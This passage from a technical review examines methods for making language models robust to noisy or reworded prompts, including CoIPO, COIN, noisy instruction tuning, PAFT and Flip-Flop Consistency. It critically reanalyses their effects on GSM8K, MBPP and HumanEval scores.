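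COIN adds the contrastive loss to the ordinary supervised loss, which rewards the model for giving the correct answer. Yan and colleagues included the supervised loss to preserve the model's ability to generate text. They scaled the contrastive loss to about the size of the supervised loss, with a maximum weight of 1,000, because accuracy fell when the contrastive loss dominated.

The published CoIPO loss contains no supervised term, but the appendix to *Towards Self-Robust LLMs* suggests that training may have included one. It lists a "contrastive loss ratio" of 1,000 and a temperature of 0.05, neither of which appears in the CoIPO formula. Yan and colleagues used the same values for COIN's maximum weight and for $\tau$. Perhaps the team trained CoIPO with a supervised loss as well, or perhaps the list includes settings for their own runs of the COIN baseline.

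The results make it more plausible that training included a supervised loss. On one task with two possible answers, CoIPO raised Llama's accuracy on clean prompts from 29.9% to 66.0%. A loss that treats correct and incorrect answers symmetrically would not obviously produce such a rise. A supervised loss could also help protect the model from damage on the mathematics and code tests, so a developer who trained with the published formula alone might get a worse result.

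The team also tested a simpler variant that compares only the probability of the correct answer after different prompts. It did nearly as well as CoIPO, averaging 62.7% against CoIPO's 63.9% for Llama, and 82.9% against 83.5% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Comparing whole distributions, as CoIPO does, therefore seems to add little.

### Training on answers of a few words

The CoIPO team took its training data from 25 subsets of FLAN, a collection of language data sets rewritten as instructions, and chose subsets with fixed answers. Yan and colleagues had also chosen 25 such subsets for COIN, with 52,002 examples in total. The tasks in the COIN subsets include judging whether a review is positive, whether one sentence follows from another and whether two sentences mean the same thing. None of the COIN subsets contains mathematics or programming.

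For each clean prompt, the CoIPO team made a noisy version using one of four methods chosen at random: misspelling words, replacing words with similar ones, inserting random ten-character strings, or inserting irrelevant phrases such as "and just reply OK". COIN's original training data contained only rewordings, because Yan and colleagues wanted a method that would also work on kinds of noise it had not been trained on.

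The team fine-tuned Alpaca, an instruction-trained version of Meta's original LLaMA-7B, and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. They trained small sets of added parameters in one pass through the data and cut off every example at 256 tokens. These choices limit how much the training could improve or damage the models. Most of the answers in the training data are a word or two long, so the loss applies at only a few positions. The training gave the models no practice in writing long solutions, such as the several sentences of working that a GSM8K problem needs.

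To measure robustness, the CoIPO team built NoisyPromptBench from five language tasks, with eight clean instructions for each. They added the same four kinds of noise they had used in training, applying the misspellings and word replacements four to eight times per prompt and the insertions once or twice. All five tasks also appear in COIN's list of training data, so good results on NoisyPromptBench show tolerance of familiar kinds of noise on familiar tasks.

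Some of this noise also changes the meaning of the prompt. In the appendix's example of word replacement, an instruction to judge a sentence's grammar no longer contains the word "grammar" and refers to "ses typist" instead. Nobody could work out the task from that instruction alone, so it doesn't fit the definition of prompt noise. Some of the clean instructions are odd too. The instructions for deciding whether a passage answers a question tell the model to reply "entailment" or "not_equivalent", but the second label belongs to a different task.

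### Accuracy on the trained tasks

CoIPO had the highest average score at every model size. The table gives average accuracy over the five tasks, and the noisy scores are also averaged over the four kinds of noise. "Supervised" means supervised fine-tuning on the noisy prompts.

| Model | Prompts | Untouched | Supervised | COIN | CoIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B (Alpaca) | Clean | 55.1 | 57.3 | 61.9 | 67.0 |
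| | Noisy | 44.5 | 54.1 | 57.8 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Clean | 75.3 | 77.9 | 82.9 | 83.9 |
| | Noisy | 71.5 | 76.6 | 81.1 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Clean | 80.0 | 80.2 | 74.9 | 85.0 |
| | Noisy | 76.8 | 79.7 | 71.1 | 83.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Clean | 84.2 | 84.2 | 82.8 | 85.4 |
| | Noisy | 79.5 | 84.0 | 81.5 | 84.9 |

Llama gained the most from CoIPO, rising 12 points on clean prompts and nearly 19 on noisy ones. Its relative degradation fell from 19% to 5.8%. Supervised fine-tuning reduced it slightly more, to 5.6%, but the fine-tuned model scored at least 9 points below the CoIPO model on both clean and noisy prompts.

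CoIPO's advantage over supervised fine-tuning shrinks in larger models. At 72 billion parameters, it is 1.2 points on clean prompts and 0.9 on noisy ones. The appendix gives a test sample of 300 questions, and the published scores are consistent with 300 questions per task, each asked with eight different instructions. If the chance variation comes mainly from the choice of questions, the advantage would have to be about 2.6 points to be statistically significant. Supervised fine-tuning on noisy prompts may therefore work just as well for a 72-billion-parameter model.

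COIN's effect on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model is the clearest loss in these results. Clean accuracy fell from 80.00% to 74.87%, more than the roughly 3 points needed for significance by the same calculation. Noisy accuracy also fell, from 76.8% to 71.1%, so the model did not become more robust in exchange. Yet COIN raised the 7-billion-parameter model's clean accuracy by nearly 8 points. The paper lists a single random seed and the same training procedure for every size, so the loss could come from an unlucky run or from settings that didn't suit the 14-billion-parameter model. In either case, a method meant to improve robustness can noticeably reduce accuracy even on the tasks it trains.

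Some of the changes probably come from the answer format. On clean prompts asking whether two sentences mean the same thing, supervised fine-tuning cut Llama's accuracy from 62.0% to 41.0%, which is worse than guessing between two options. The hair question, from FLAN's version of a similar task, takes "yes" or "no" as its answer, but NoisyPromptBench requires "equivalent" or "not_equivalent". A fine-tuned model could judge the sentences correctly and still be marked wrong for answering "yes".

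The team also compared CoIPO with methods that repair the prompt before the model reads it. These leave the model's parameters unchanged, so they cannot cause forgetting. On NoisyPromptBench, a repair method called BATprompt averaged 73.4% on noisy prompts, about 2 points above the untouched 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 10 below CoIPO. It took an extra 16 seconds per prompt. Repair can also lower accuracy on clean prompts, as when another method, PromptAgent, scored 37.9% on the sentence-comparison task, against 61.2% for the untouched model.

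### GSM8K and MBPP

The team recognised that better robustness would be unacceptable if it weakened other abilities, so they tested the original and CoIPO-trained models on GSM8K and MBPP with ordinary prompts. The published percentages match whole numbers of problems out of 1,319 for GSM8K and 500 for MBPP. With those sizes, the formula for two independent samples gives the following 95% intervals, in percentage points.

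| Test | Model | Untouched (%) | CoIPO (%) | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-7B | 7.20 | 6.29 | −0.9 | −2.8 to +1.0 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.05 | 74.37 | +4.3 | +0.9 to +7.7 |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | 75.66 | 84.76 | +9.1 | +6.1 to +12.1 |
| | Qwen2.5-72B | 80.97 | 86.28 | +5.3 | +2.5 to +8.1 |
| MBPP | Llama-7B | 18.0 | 17.8 | −0.2 | −5.0 to +4.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.6 | 32.8 | −2.8 | −8.7 to +3.1 |
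| | Qwen2.5-14B | 36.4 | 43.2 | +6.8 | +0.7 to +12.9 |
| | Qwen2.5-72B | 74.2 | 77.0 | +2.8 | −2.5 to +8.1 |

All three losses could be due to chance. The three Qwen gains on GSM8K are statistically significant at the 5% level, as is the 14-billion-parameter model's gain on MBPP. But making eight comparisons increases the likelihood that at least one will appear significant by chance. A common correction divides the 5% error rate by eight, which raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to about 2.73. Only the two larger Qwen models' gains on GSM8K exceed that threshold.

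The team wrote that CoIPO "does not degrade performance on these tasks" and slightly improves it overall. That fairly describes the larger models' scores but is too confident for the smaller models. Llama's interval on GSM8K includes a loss of 2.8 points, more than a third of its original score. Llama solves only 95 of the 1,319 problems, so it has little mathematical ability to lose, and its result provides almost no evidence about the effect on a capable model. The smallest Qwen model's interval on MBPP includes a loss of 8.7 points, about a quarter of its score.

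That model's drop on MBPP, from 178 problems solved before training to 164 afterwards, may be statistically significant. It would be under McNemar's test if the two versions had different outcomes on 50 problems or fewer, but *Towards Self-Robust LLMs* gives only the total scores.

The intervals also leave out variation between training runs, which could matter because the team trained the method with a single seed. COIN's results differed greatly between the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, which is a reason not to assume that one run is representative.

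### Low starting scores and the missing control

Without further training, the Qwen models scored surprisingly low on GSM8K. Qwen, the Alibaba group that develops them, published much higher scores for its base models, which it tested with four solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | Published by Qwen (%) | Untouched, CoIPO team's test (%) | After CoIPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.4 | 70.1 | 74.4 |
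| Qwen2.5-14B | 90.2 | 75.7 | 84.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 91.5 | 81.0 | 86.3 |

All three models scored lower after CoIPO training than Qwen had reported for them without it. The two groups may have used different prompts, numbers of examples or rules for extracting answers, so CoIPO didn't necessarily make the models worse. The lower scores do suggest that the CoIPO team's test underestimated what the models could do before CoIPO training. Training could then raise their scores by correcting whatever caused the underestimate, without improving their arithmetic.

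The differences on MBPP are even larger. Qwen reported 74.9% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 76.7% for the 14-billion-parameter one, while the CoIPO team measured 35.6% and 36.4%. The largest model scored 74.2% in the team's test, about twice the 14-billion-parameter model's score, whereas Qwen's figure rose only to 84.7%. The versions of MBPP may differ, but a gap of 40 points probably means that the smaller models often wrote usable programs in a form that the test did not accept. If so, the 14-billion-parameter model's gain of 6.8 points could come from a small change in how it begins or ends a program.

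Answer extraction could have a similar effect on GSM8K. The team used the lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source test program that can score GSM8K with a strict or a lenient rule, but they report one "exact match" score without naming the rule. A base model often keeps writing after solving a problem, for instance by inventing another one, and a lenient rule may then pick up the wrong number. Training on answers of a word or two might teach the model to stop sooner.

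This explanation is unproven, but it is more plausible than a 9-point gain in mathematical ability from training on sentence comparison and sentiment. COIN's results are also evidence against a real gain in reasoning. Compared with supervised training on the same data, COIN raised accuracy by 6.3 points on judging grammar and 5.4 on recognising paraphrases, but by only 1.7 on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Yan and colleagues suggested that making the representations of equivalent prompts more alike may not improve reasoning.

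A change in format could also hide a real loss in reasoning. If better formatting added 12 points to the 14-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score and weaker reasoning removed 3, the score would rise by the observed 9 points. The lower end of the interval, a gain of 6.1 points, does not rule this out, because the interval accounts for chance in the choice of problems but not for systematic errors in marking.

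A control trained only on clean prompts would help separate these effects. If its GSM8K score also rose from 76% to 85%, the noise would not explain the gain. An exact control is difficult for CoIPO, but this one could keep the second term of the loss, which separates the prompt from an unrelated one, and any supervised loss.

The team had already trained supervised and COIN versions of every model but did not report their scores on GSM8K or MBPP. The supervised models' scores would have shown whether any fine-tuning on this data improves results on these benchmarks. The 14-billion-parameter COIN model's scores would have been especially informative, because that model had lost 5 points on its own training tasks and might have lost mathematical ability too.

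The team also did not add noise to the GSM8K or MBPP prompts. Their results therefore don't show whether the tolerance that the models learned from short language questions extends to misspelt mathematics problems. If it does not, a developer who accepted some loss of accuracy on clean mathematics problems would get no improvement on misspelt ones in return.

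## Instruction tuning on garbled or varied instructions

In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) trained four models on clean instructions as controls, and trained other versions of each with noise in 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the instructions. On clean GSM8K problems, the models trained entirely on noisy instructions scored within 0.6 points of their controls. This is better evidence than CoIPO's that training on noisy prompts does not weaken school-level mathematics, because the CoIPO team had no control model trained on clean prompts. But the noisy training also did little to improve accuracy on noisy problems, so it may have left the clean scores nearly unchanged because it had little effect on the models at all. The experiment did not test coding.

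### Six kinds of noise

Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on a wide mix of requests and answers, and is usually an early step in turning a raw language model into an assistant. Alajrami and colleagues combined 122,806 examples from three public collections. GPT4-Alpaca supplied 52,002 examples with answers from GPT-4, Super-Natural Instructions supplied 55,793 examples of tasks such as classification and translation, and Dolly supplied 15,011 human-written examples, including brainstorming and creative writing.

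Many of the examples have two parts, such as a request to simplify a paragraph and the paragraph itself, and the noise was added only to the request. The table shows one instruction with each kind of noise. The two deletion rows apply the published rules to that instruction, and the other rows are the paper's own examples.

| Noise | Instruction |
|---|---|
| None | Rewrite the given paragraph in a shorter, easier to understand form. |
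| Stop words deleted | Rewrite given paragraph shorter, easier understand form. |
| Random words deleted | Rewrite the paragraph in shorter, to understand form. |
| Words shuffled | Rewrite shorter given paragraph in a easier, the to understand form. |
| Words replaced | Rewrite the previous paragraph in a new, easier to understand it. |
| Words inserted | Rewrite the given paragraph in a shorter form, easier than to understand form better. |
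| Misspellings | Rewrite the givdn paragraphu in a shorter, easier to understand frm. |

Except for the deletion of stop words (short grammatical words such as "the" and "of"), each method affects about a quarter of the words. For replacements and insertions, BERT, an older language model, fills in blanks with words that fit the context but may not fit the meaning.

Some of these changes alter the task. In one test question, "correct" became "following", so the model had to say which sentence had "the following adjective order". Llama-70B chose the wrong option, but a person could only have guessed what the question meant. This change, like some of the CoIPO team's noise, does not fit the definition of prompt noise. The same model handled similar questions that contained misspellings or lacked stop words.

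Alajrami and colleagues made five versions of the training data, with noise in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the instructions. They divided the noisy instructions evenly among the six kinds of noise. They then fine-tuned four models on each version, for a total of 20 fine-tuned models. The four were Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters and Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion, all base models with no earlier instruction tuning. In each run, they trained only a small set of added parameters, for one pass through the data. The models trained on the 0% version are the clean-trained controls.

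### Clean accuracy on GSM8K

The table shows percentage accuracy on clean GSM8K problems by the share of training instructions that contained noise. The prompts included eight solved examples, and the models wrote out their working.

| Model | Untuned | 0% (control) | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 79.9 | 80.6 | 81.1 | 80.6 | 80.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama-8B | 56.3 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 58.2 | 57.4 | 58.4 |
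| Qwen-72B | 88.8 | 90.0 | 89.9 | 89.9 | 90.3 | 90.2 |
| Llama-70B | 80.2 | 82.3 | 82.1 | 80.2 | 81.6 | 82.0 |

Fine-tuning on clean instructions raised every model's score by 0.7 to 2.1 points, and adding noise made little difference. If the test used all 1,319 problems, a single model's score would have to fall 2.3 to 3.8 points below its control's for the loss to be statistically significant. The largest fall was 2.1 points, for Llama-70B with noise in half of its instructions, and that model scored higher with more noise.

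Averaging across the four models gives a more precise estimate. The models trained only on noisy instructions scored 0.2 points below their controls. If chance affected the four comparisons independently, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 1.4.

The interval does not cover chance variation in training. Alajrami and colleagues report standard deviations over three runs, but they do so even for the untuned models, so they probably repeated the test and not the training. Some of their other results suggest that training runs do vary. On clean questions from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, Llama-8B scored 63.0, 66.0, 62.7, 62.9 and 66.2 as the share of noisy instructions rose from 0% to 100%. It would be strange for noise to raise the score at 25%, have no such effect at 50% and raise it again at 100%. Chance in training or a quirk of marking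 is a more likely explanation, and either could change a GSM8K score by a similar amount.

Alajrami and colleagues suggest that smaller models do better on GSM8K when trained with less noise, perhaps because incomplete instructions are harder for them to learn from. Their scores offer little support for this. Qwen-7B's best and worst results after fine-tuning differ by 1.1 points, a gap that could easily be due to chance, and Llama-8B scored 58.4% whether none or all of its training instructions were noisy.

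### Little improvement on noisy prompts

The next table gives the full design's six scores for each model and test. "Noise-trained" means noise in every training instruction, and the noisy tests have noise in every prompt. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level.

| Test | Model | Clean: untuned | Clean: control | Clean: noise-trained | Noisy: untuned | Noisy: control | Noisy: noise-trained |
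|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen-7B | 79.9 | 80.6 | 80.0 | 42.7 | 44.6 | 45.1 |
| | Llama-8B | 56.3 | 58.4 | 58.4 | 30.5 | 28.1 | 27.8 |
| | Qwen-72B | 88.8 | 90.0 | 90.2 | 53.0 | 55.0 | 55.9 |
| | Llama-70B | 80.2 | 82.3 | 82.0 | 43.9 | 47.5 | 48.8 |
| MMLU | Qwen-7B | 74.3 | 74.3 | 74.3 | 68.6 | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| | Llama-8B | 65.8 | 65.8 | 66.0 | 60.8 | 60.7 | 61.2 |
| | Qwen-72B | 85.7 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 80.3 | 80.5 | 80.6 |
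| | Llama-70B | 75.8 | 78.1 | 78.6 | 68.5 | 71.4 | 72.8 |
| BBH | Qwen-7B | 66.7 | 66.8 | 66.6 | 54.9 | 50.6 | 53.8 |
| | Llama-8B | 64.5 | 63.0 | 66.2 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| | Qwen-72B | 82.7 | 83.8 | 83.6 | 68.1 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| | Llama-70B | 78.3 | 81.8 | 81.7 | 68.1 | 70.1 | 70.8 |

Noise training does not appear to lower clean accuracy on MMLU or BBH either. The largest loss relative to a control is 0.2 points. But the gains on noisy prompts are also small. On GSM8K, the noise-trained models scored an average of 0.6 points higher than their controls. Qwen-7B's relative degradation on GSM8K fell from 44.7% to 43.6%, and nearly half of that improvement came from its slightly lower clean score. Its 3.2-point gain on noisy BBH is the largest in the table, but it recovered only part of the loss from clean instruction tuning.

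This limits what the experiment can show about harm to mathematical reasoning and coding. A developer who wants a model that handles noisy problems well would need training with a much larger effect, which might also do more harm. The training in this experiment was fairly gentle. It used a single pass, a small number of trainable parameters, and a low learning rate for this kind of fine-tuning (0.00001), which kept each adjustment small.

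When Qwen-72B had to answer BBH questions without showing its working, it scored 26.4% before fine-tuning, 67.1% after training on noisy instructions and 66.6% after training on clean ones. The clean-trained control therefore matched nearly all of the 40-point gain without any noise. The untuned model scored 82.7% when it could write out its reasoning, so most of the gain probably comes from learning to give an answer in the expected form.

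Repairing instructions before the model acts on them has had a larger effect, though on easier tasks. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) searched for the most harmful typos and word replacements, then asked a language model to undo them. The average relative drop in performance was 12.6% without repair, 7.0% when an ordinary model repaired the instruction repeatedly until nothing changed, and 5.1% with a model trained for the job. Accuracy on clean instructions barely changed because the repair left them almost intact. All three test tasks were classification, so the results do not show whether repair would preserve the details of a mathematics problem or a program.

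### Problems with missing numbers

Noise cut the Qwen-72B control's GSM8K score by 35 points but its MMLU score by only 5. A likely reason is that the noise made many math problems impossible to solve. MMLU questions come with answer options, and BBH questions often have most of their content in a separate input. GSM8K problems have no separate input, so the noise presumably altered the problem itself.

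Alajrami and colleagues do not mention exempting numbers from deletion or replacement. Random deletion therefore removes any given number about a quarter of the time, so a problem with three numbers keeps all of them only about 42% of the time ($0.75^3$). Replacement selects words at the same rate and can change one number into another.

Deletion and replacement together account for a third of the noisy problems. If every problem needed three numbers, these two methods would damage at least one number in about 19% of the whole test. Misspelling can also change numbers, and shuffling can attach a number to the wrong object. Even deleting stop words can do harm, because common stop-word lists include "more" and "each".

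The 19% is a rough estimate, but it suggests that much of the drop in performance on noisy GSM8K problems comes from lost information rather than poor tolerance of noise. This also helps explain why training on noisy instructions brought so little improvement, because training can't teach a model to recover a number that is no longer in the prompt.

Training on instructions with deleted words could also have harmed the models by teaching them to invent missing details. Scores on clean GSM8K problems show no sign of this, but the training data were mostly general requests, and the inputs supplied separately from the instructions were left clean. Training on mathematics problems with missing numbers would be a harsher test.

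### GSM8K scores that rise with noise

Alajrami and colleagues also tested the models on sets in which only some prompts contained noise. Scores on these mixed sets should lie between the clean and fully noisy scores, and on MMLU they always do. They do on BBH too, except that three of the fine-tuned Llama-8B models scored up to 1.7 points higher with noise in a quarter of the prompts than with none. The untuned Qwen-7B scored 66.7% on clean BBH questions, 54.9% on noisy ones, and 60.8%, exactly halfway between, on an even mixture.

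On GSM8K, the same model's score drops from 79.9% to 12.5% when a quarter of the problems contain noise, then rises as the share of noisy problems increases.

| Share of problems with noise | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported accuracy (%) | 12.5 | 22.9 | 33.0 | 42.7 |
| Accuracy expected from the mixture (%) | 70.6 | 61.3 | 52.0 | 42.7 |
| Reported accuracy divided by the noisy share (%) | 50.0 | 45.8 | 44.0 | 42.7 |

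The last row is nearly constant, as if the models had received credit only for noisy problems. If Qwen-7B solved noisy problems as often in the mixed tests as in the fully noisy one, it must have received credit for only 2% to 4% of the clean problems, although it solved 80% of them in the fully clean test. Adding noise to one problem cannot make a model fail another unless the two share a prompt.

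All four models show the same pattern before and after fine-tuning, and the appendix shows it again for models that answered without showing their working. The paper does not comment on it. The most likely cause is an error in assembling or marking the mixed GSM8K tests, such as checking clean problems against the wrong answers. This is an inference from the scores, because the paper does not describe this step in enough detail to confirm it.

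The comparisons above rely on the fully clean and fully noisy tests because these involve no mixing and their scores are plausible. The mixed GSM8K scores are not good evidence for or against robustness. Alajrami and colleagues include the mixed scores in their summary of results, but their conclusions about MMLU and BBH do not depend on them.

### A loss that came with clean data too

Instruction tuning raised GSM8K scores in the main experiment but lowered them in a smaller one, in which Alajrami and colleagues trained Llama-8B on Dolly alone. They used three versions of the data: the original, one with stop words deleted from every instruction, and one with a quarter of the words shuffled. All the tests used clean prompts.

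| Training | MMLU | BBH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 65.8 | 65.8 | 55.8 |
| Dolly, clean | 64.2 | 62.5 | 50.0 |
| Dolly, stop words deleted | 64.6 | 63.1 | 50.5 |
| Dolly, words shuffled | 64.3 | 60.6 | 50.5 |

Training on instructions without stop words lowered the GSM8K score by 5.3 points relative to the untuned model. Training on clean instructions lowered it by 5.8 points, so the noise does not explain the loss.

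The GSM8K scores are less precise than those in the main experiment. Every fine-tuned model's score is a whole or half percent, as a test of 200 problems would produce, and the untuned model's score differs slightly from its score in the main results. With 200 problems and accuracy near 50%, a difference between two models must reach 9.8 points to be significant if their scores are independent. The fall from 55.8% to 50.0% could therefore be chance, although scores on BBH and MMLU also fell, and the 1.6-point fall on MMLU is significant because that test has about 14,000 questions. By the same calculation, the 0.5-point difference between clean and noisy training doesn't rule out a sizeable effect of noise in either direction.

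The loss also depends on what else is in the training data. The full mixture, one-eighth of which was Dolly, raised Llama-8B's GSM8K score by 2.1 points. Training on clean GPT4-Alpaca alone left the score almost unchanged at 56.0%. Using Dolly instead of GPT4-Alpaca lowered the score by 6 points, while adding noise to Dolly changed it by half a point.

Alajrami and colleagues also shuffled 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the words in each GPT4-Alpaca instruction. After training on these, Llama-8B scored 59.5%, 60.5%, 56.5% and 58.0% respectively on GSM8K, all higher than after training on clean instructions. They suggest that heavy noise acts as regularisation, making a model rely less on exact wording. The gains of 0.5 to 4.5 points are too small for a test of this size to confirm, and they do not grow steadily with the amount of shuffling. Still, the model trained on fully shuffled instructions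 showed no loss in mathematics. A shuffled instruction keeps all its words, which are often enough to identify the task.

### Varying the wording during training

Developers can also train a model on many well-formed rewordings of an instruction. This is a milder kind of prompt noise than scrambling, and it avoids teaching the model to answer requests that make no sense.

*PAFT* (Wei, Shu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that ordinary fine-tuning on one task with one fixed instruction may make a model depend on that instruction. In the paper's example, two instructions that differed by a single word gave accuracies of 86.3% and 66.9% on the same questions.

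Their method, prompt-agnostic fine-tuning, changes the instruction throughout training. Ten language models write instructions for a task, half of them with human-written examples to follow and half without. About 400 instructions go into a training pool and 50 stay out for testing. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Draw an instruction $p$ at random from the pool $P$.
2. Combine it with the next training question $x$ and adjust the model to make the correct answer $y$ more likely.
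3. Keep the same instruction for $K$ adjustments, then draw another.

The loss for each example is the ordinary supervised one, so over a long run the method approximately minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{p \sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid p, x)\right],$$

where $D$ is the training data. The correct answer appears in this loss, unlike in CoIPO's published formula, so a model cannot lower it by becoming consistently wrong.

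Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on tests of everyday reasoning and reading comprehension, then measured accuracy with the 50 unseen instructions. Fine-tuning with one human-written instruction averaged 81.9%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points across instructions. The best of the other single-instruction methods averaged 83.3%, with a standard deviation of 3.6, and PAFT averaged 87.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.6. The single-instruction models are reasonable controls because they trained on the same questions. But these averages do not show how accurate each control was with the instruction it had trained on, where any harm from varying the wording would be most likely to appear.

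This first version of the work, from February 2025, did not test mathematics or code. The version published that November, *PAFT* (Wei, Ou and colleagues, 2025), added reinforcement learning and reported better performance on mathematical reasoning, tool use and question answering. Its abstract gives an overall 7% gain in accuracy on unseen instructions, but no separate figure for mathematics, and does not mention writing code. This gain is evidence against a loss in mathematical reasoning when training includes varied instructions for mathematics. However, PAFT builds its instructions separately for each task, so the result probably does not show whether varying the instructions for one task harms abilities that the training leaves out.

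### Training towards the majority answer

PAFT needs correct answers to train on. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with the answer that a model gives to most wordings of a question. This majority answer is more likely to be correct than a single answer because a model's wrong answers tend to vary more across wordings than its right ones.

Suppose a question has five wordings and two possible answers, and the model gives "yes" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. Four of the five wordings favour "yes", so that becomes the training answer $y^*$. The first part of the loss raises its probability under every wording $x_v$:

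$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{majority}} = -\frac{\lambda}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V} \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x_v),$$

where $V$ is the number of wordings and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this part.

A second part pulls the less confident wordings towards the more confident ones. If the confident group is the top three wordings, their average probability of "yes" is 0.88, and training pulls the other two, at 0.60 and 0.30, towards that average. The pull is stronger when the gap between the groups is larger. A further term brings the confident wordings closer to one another. An earlier method, swarm distillation, in effect pulls all the wordings towards their common average, 0.71 in this example, so it would make the model less certain on the best wordings.

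The method skips a question if no answer gets more than half of the votes. If all the wordings lead to the same answer with enough confidence, the method raises the probability of that answer and reduces the remaining differences, without dividing the wordings into groups.

Hejabi and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 11 classification datasets. They measured agreement, the chance that two random wordings of a question get the same answer, and F1, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. Average agreement rose by 11.6 points and F1 by 8.9 for the Qwen model, and by 14.2 and 8.0 for the Llama model. Training Qwen on the majority answer alone raised the two scores by 11.7 and 8.4, so the more elaborate second part of the training added little.

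When the majority answer is wrong, training makes the error more consistent. On a task that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, Qwen's agreement rose from 85.0% to 87.0% while its F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0. Llama's agreement rose from 59.5% to 65.1% while its F1 fell from 35.4 to 29.8.

The gains carried over to tasks outside the training data. When Hejabi and colleagues trained Qwen on one dataset and tested it on the others, F1 rose in 74 of 80 combinations. But every task was classification in English, with a short list of possible answers. They did not test step-by-step reasoning or code, so their results give no direct evidence on whether the method weakens a model's mathematical reasoning or coding.

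A related use of majority answers has helped with mathematics. Hejabi and colleagues report that Huang and colleagues (2023) had a model solve each question several times, then fine-tuned it on the solutions that reached the most common answer. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by up to 7.7%. The model trained on full worked solutions to the same wording of a problem, which differs from learning to give the same one-word answer to different wordings.

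## Code models fine-tuned on perturbed instructions

Like Alajrami and colleagues, Liu and colleagues compared noise-trained models with clean-trained controls, but they also tested coding. They fine-tuned small code models on programming instructions, adding noise ("perturbations") to some versions of the data. On clean HumanEval problems, the noise-trained models scored an average of 29.9%, one percentage point below their controls. This apparent loss was small, fewer than two problems out of 161. On noisy problems they scored 26.8%, half a point above the controls, a small gain compared with the 20 points that ordinary fine-tuning had already added.

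### Nine kinds of noise

Liu and colleagues trained on 30,087 programming requests with answers, a little over half of them in Python. These are the ordinary coding data from SafeCoder, without its security data. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024) introduced SafeCoder as a training method to make models write safer code. It raised the share of secure programs by about 30 percentage points, to roughly 90%, while the models stayed about as useful on HumanEval and MBPP. Fine-tuning for a secondary goal therefore doesn't have to reduce coding ability.

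They added noise only to the natural-language part of the instructions. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code*, an earlier paper by the same group (Liu, Foundjem and colleagues, 2025), gives examples from a task about finding the largest number so far in a list.

| Level | Kinds of noise | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Typos, swapped letters, changed case | "rolling" becomes "rollibg" |
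| Word | Added synonyms, replaced words, changed word endings | "generate" becomes "generate beget" |
| Sentence | Translation into another language and back, past tense, future tense | "rolling maximum" becomes "rotating maximum" |

Some of this noise makes the task ambiguous. In one HumanEval problem, the model must write a function that checks whether a list contains two numbers closer together than a threshold. In a noisy version, the function must check that "any two numbers are closer together than the given threshold", which could mean every pair. The examples in the prompt resolve the ambiguity, because one of them returns True for a list in which most of the numbers are far apart.

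Liu and colleagues built 33 training sets. One is clean, nine contain a single kind of noise each, three mix the kinds within one level, and one mixes all nine. Fifteen more vary the share of noisy instructions, and four vary the amount of data. They trained six models on each set, for a total of 198 trained models. The six include CodeLlama-7B twice, at full precision (32 bits per number) and half precision (16 bits). The others are StarCoder with 1 and 3 billion parameters, CodeGen-2B and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B.

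Fine-tuning updated all the parameters of StarCoder-1B and DeepSeek-Coder, but only a small set of added parameters in the other models. Most models were trained for two passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.00002, while CodeLlama was trained for five passes at 0.001, a rate fifty times as high.

### What the noise added

The table shows pass@1 on HumanEval in percent. All the instructions used to train the noise-trained models contained noise, with the nine kinds mixed, and the noisy test uses the same mixture.

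| Model | Clean: untouched | Clean: control | Clean: noise-trained | Noisy: untouched | Noisy: control | Noisy: noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 15.3 | 21.3 | 20.2 | 3.0 | 17.9 | 17.7 |
| StarCoder-3B | 20.2 | 25.3 | 24.3 | 3.1 | 23.6 | 23.8 |
| CodeGen-2B | 14.3 | 13.8 | 14.2 | 4.7 | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| CodeLlama-7B, full precision | 28.7 | 35.4 | 33.0 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 29.3 |
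| CodeLlama-7B, half precision | 28.6 | 37.9 | 37.5 | 3.1 | 31.3 | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 49.4 | 51.5 | 50.0 | 20.2 | 45.2 | 42.4 |
| Average | 26.1 | 30.9 | 29.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 26.8 |

Fine-tuning on clean instructions raised average accuracy on noisy prompts from 6.2% to 26.3%, and adding noise to the training raised it to 26.8%. About 98% of the total gain therefore came from fine-tuning on clean instructions.

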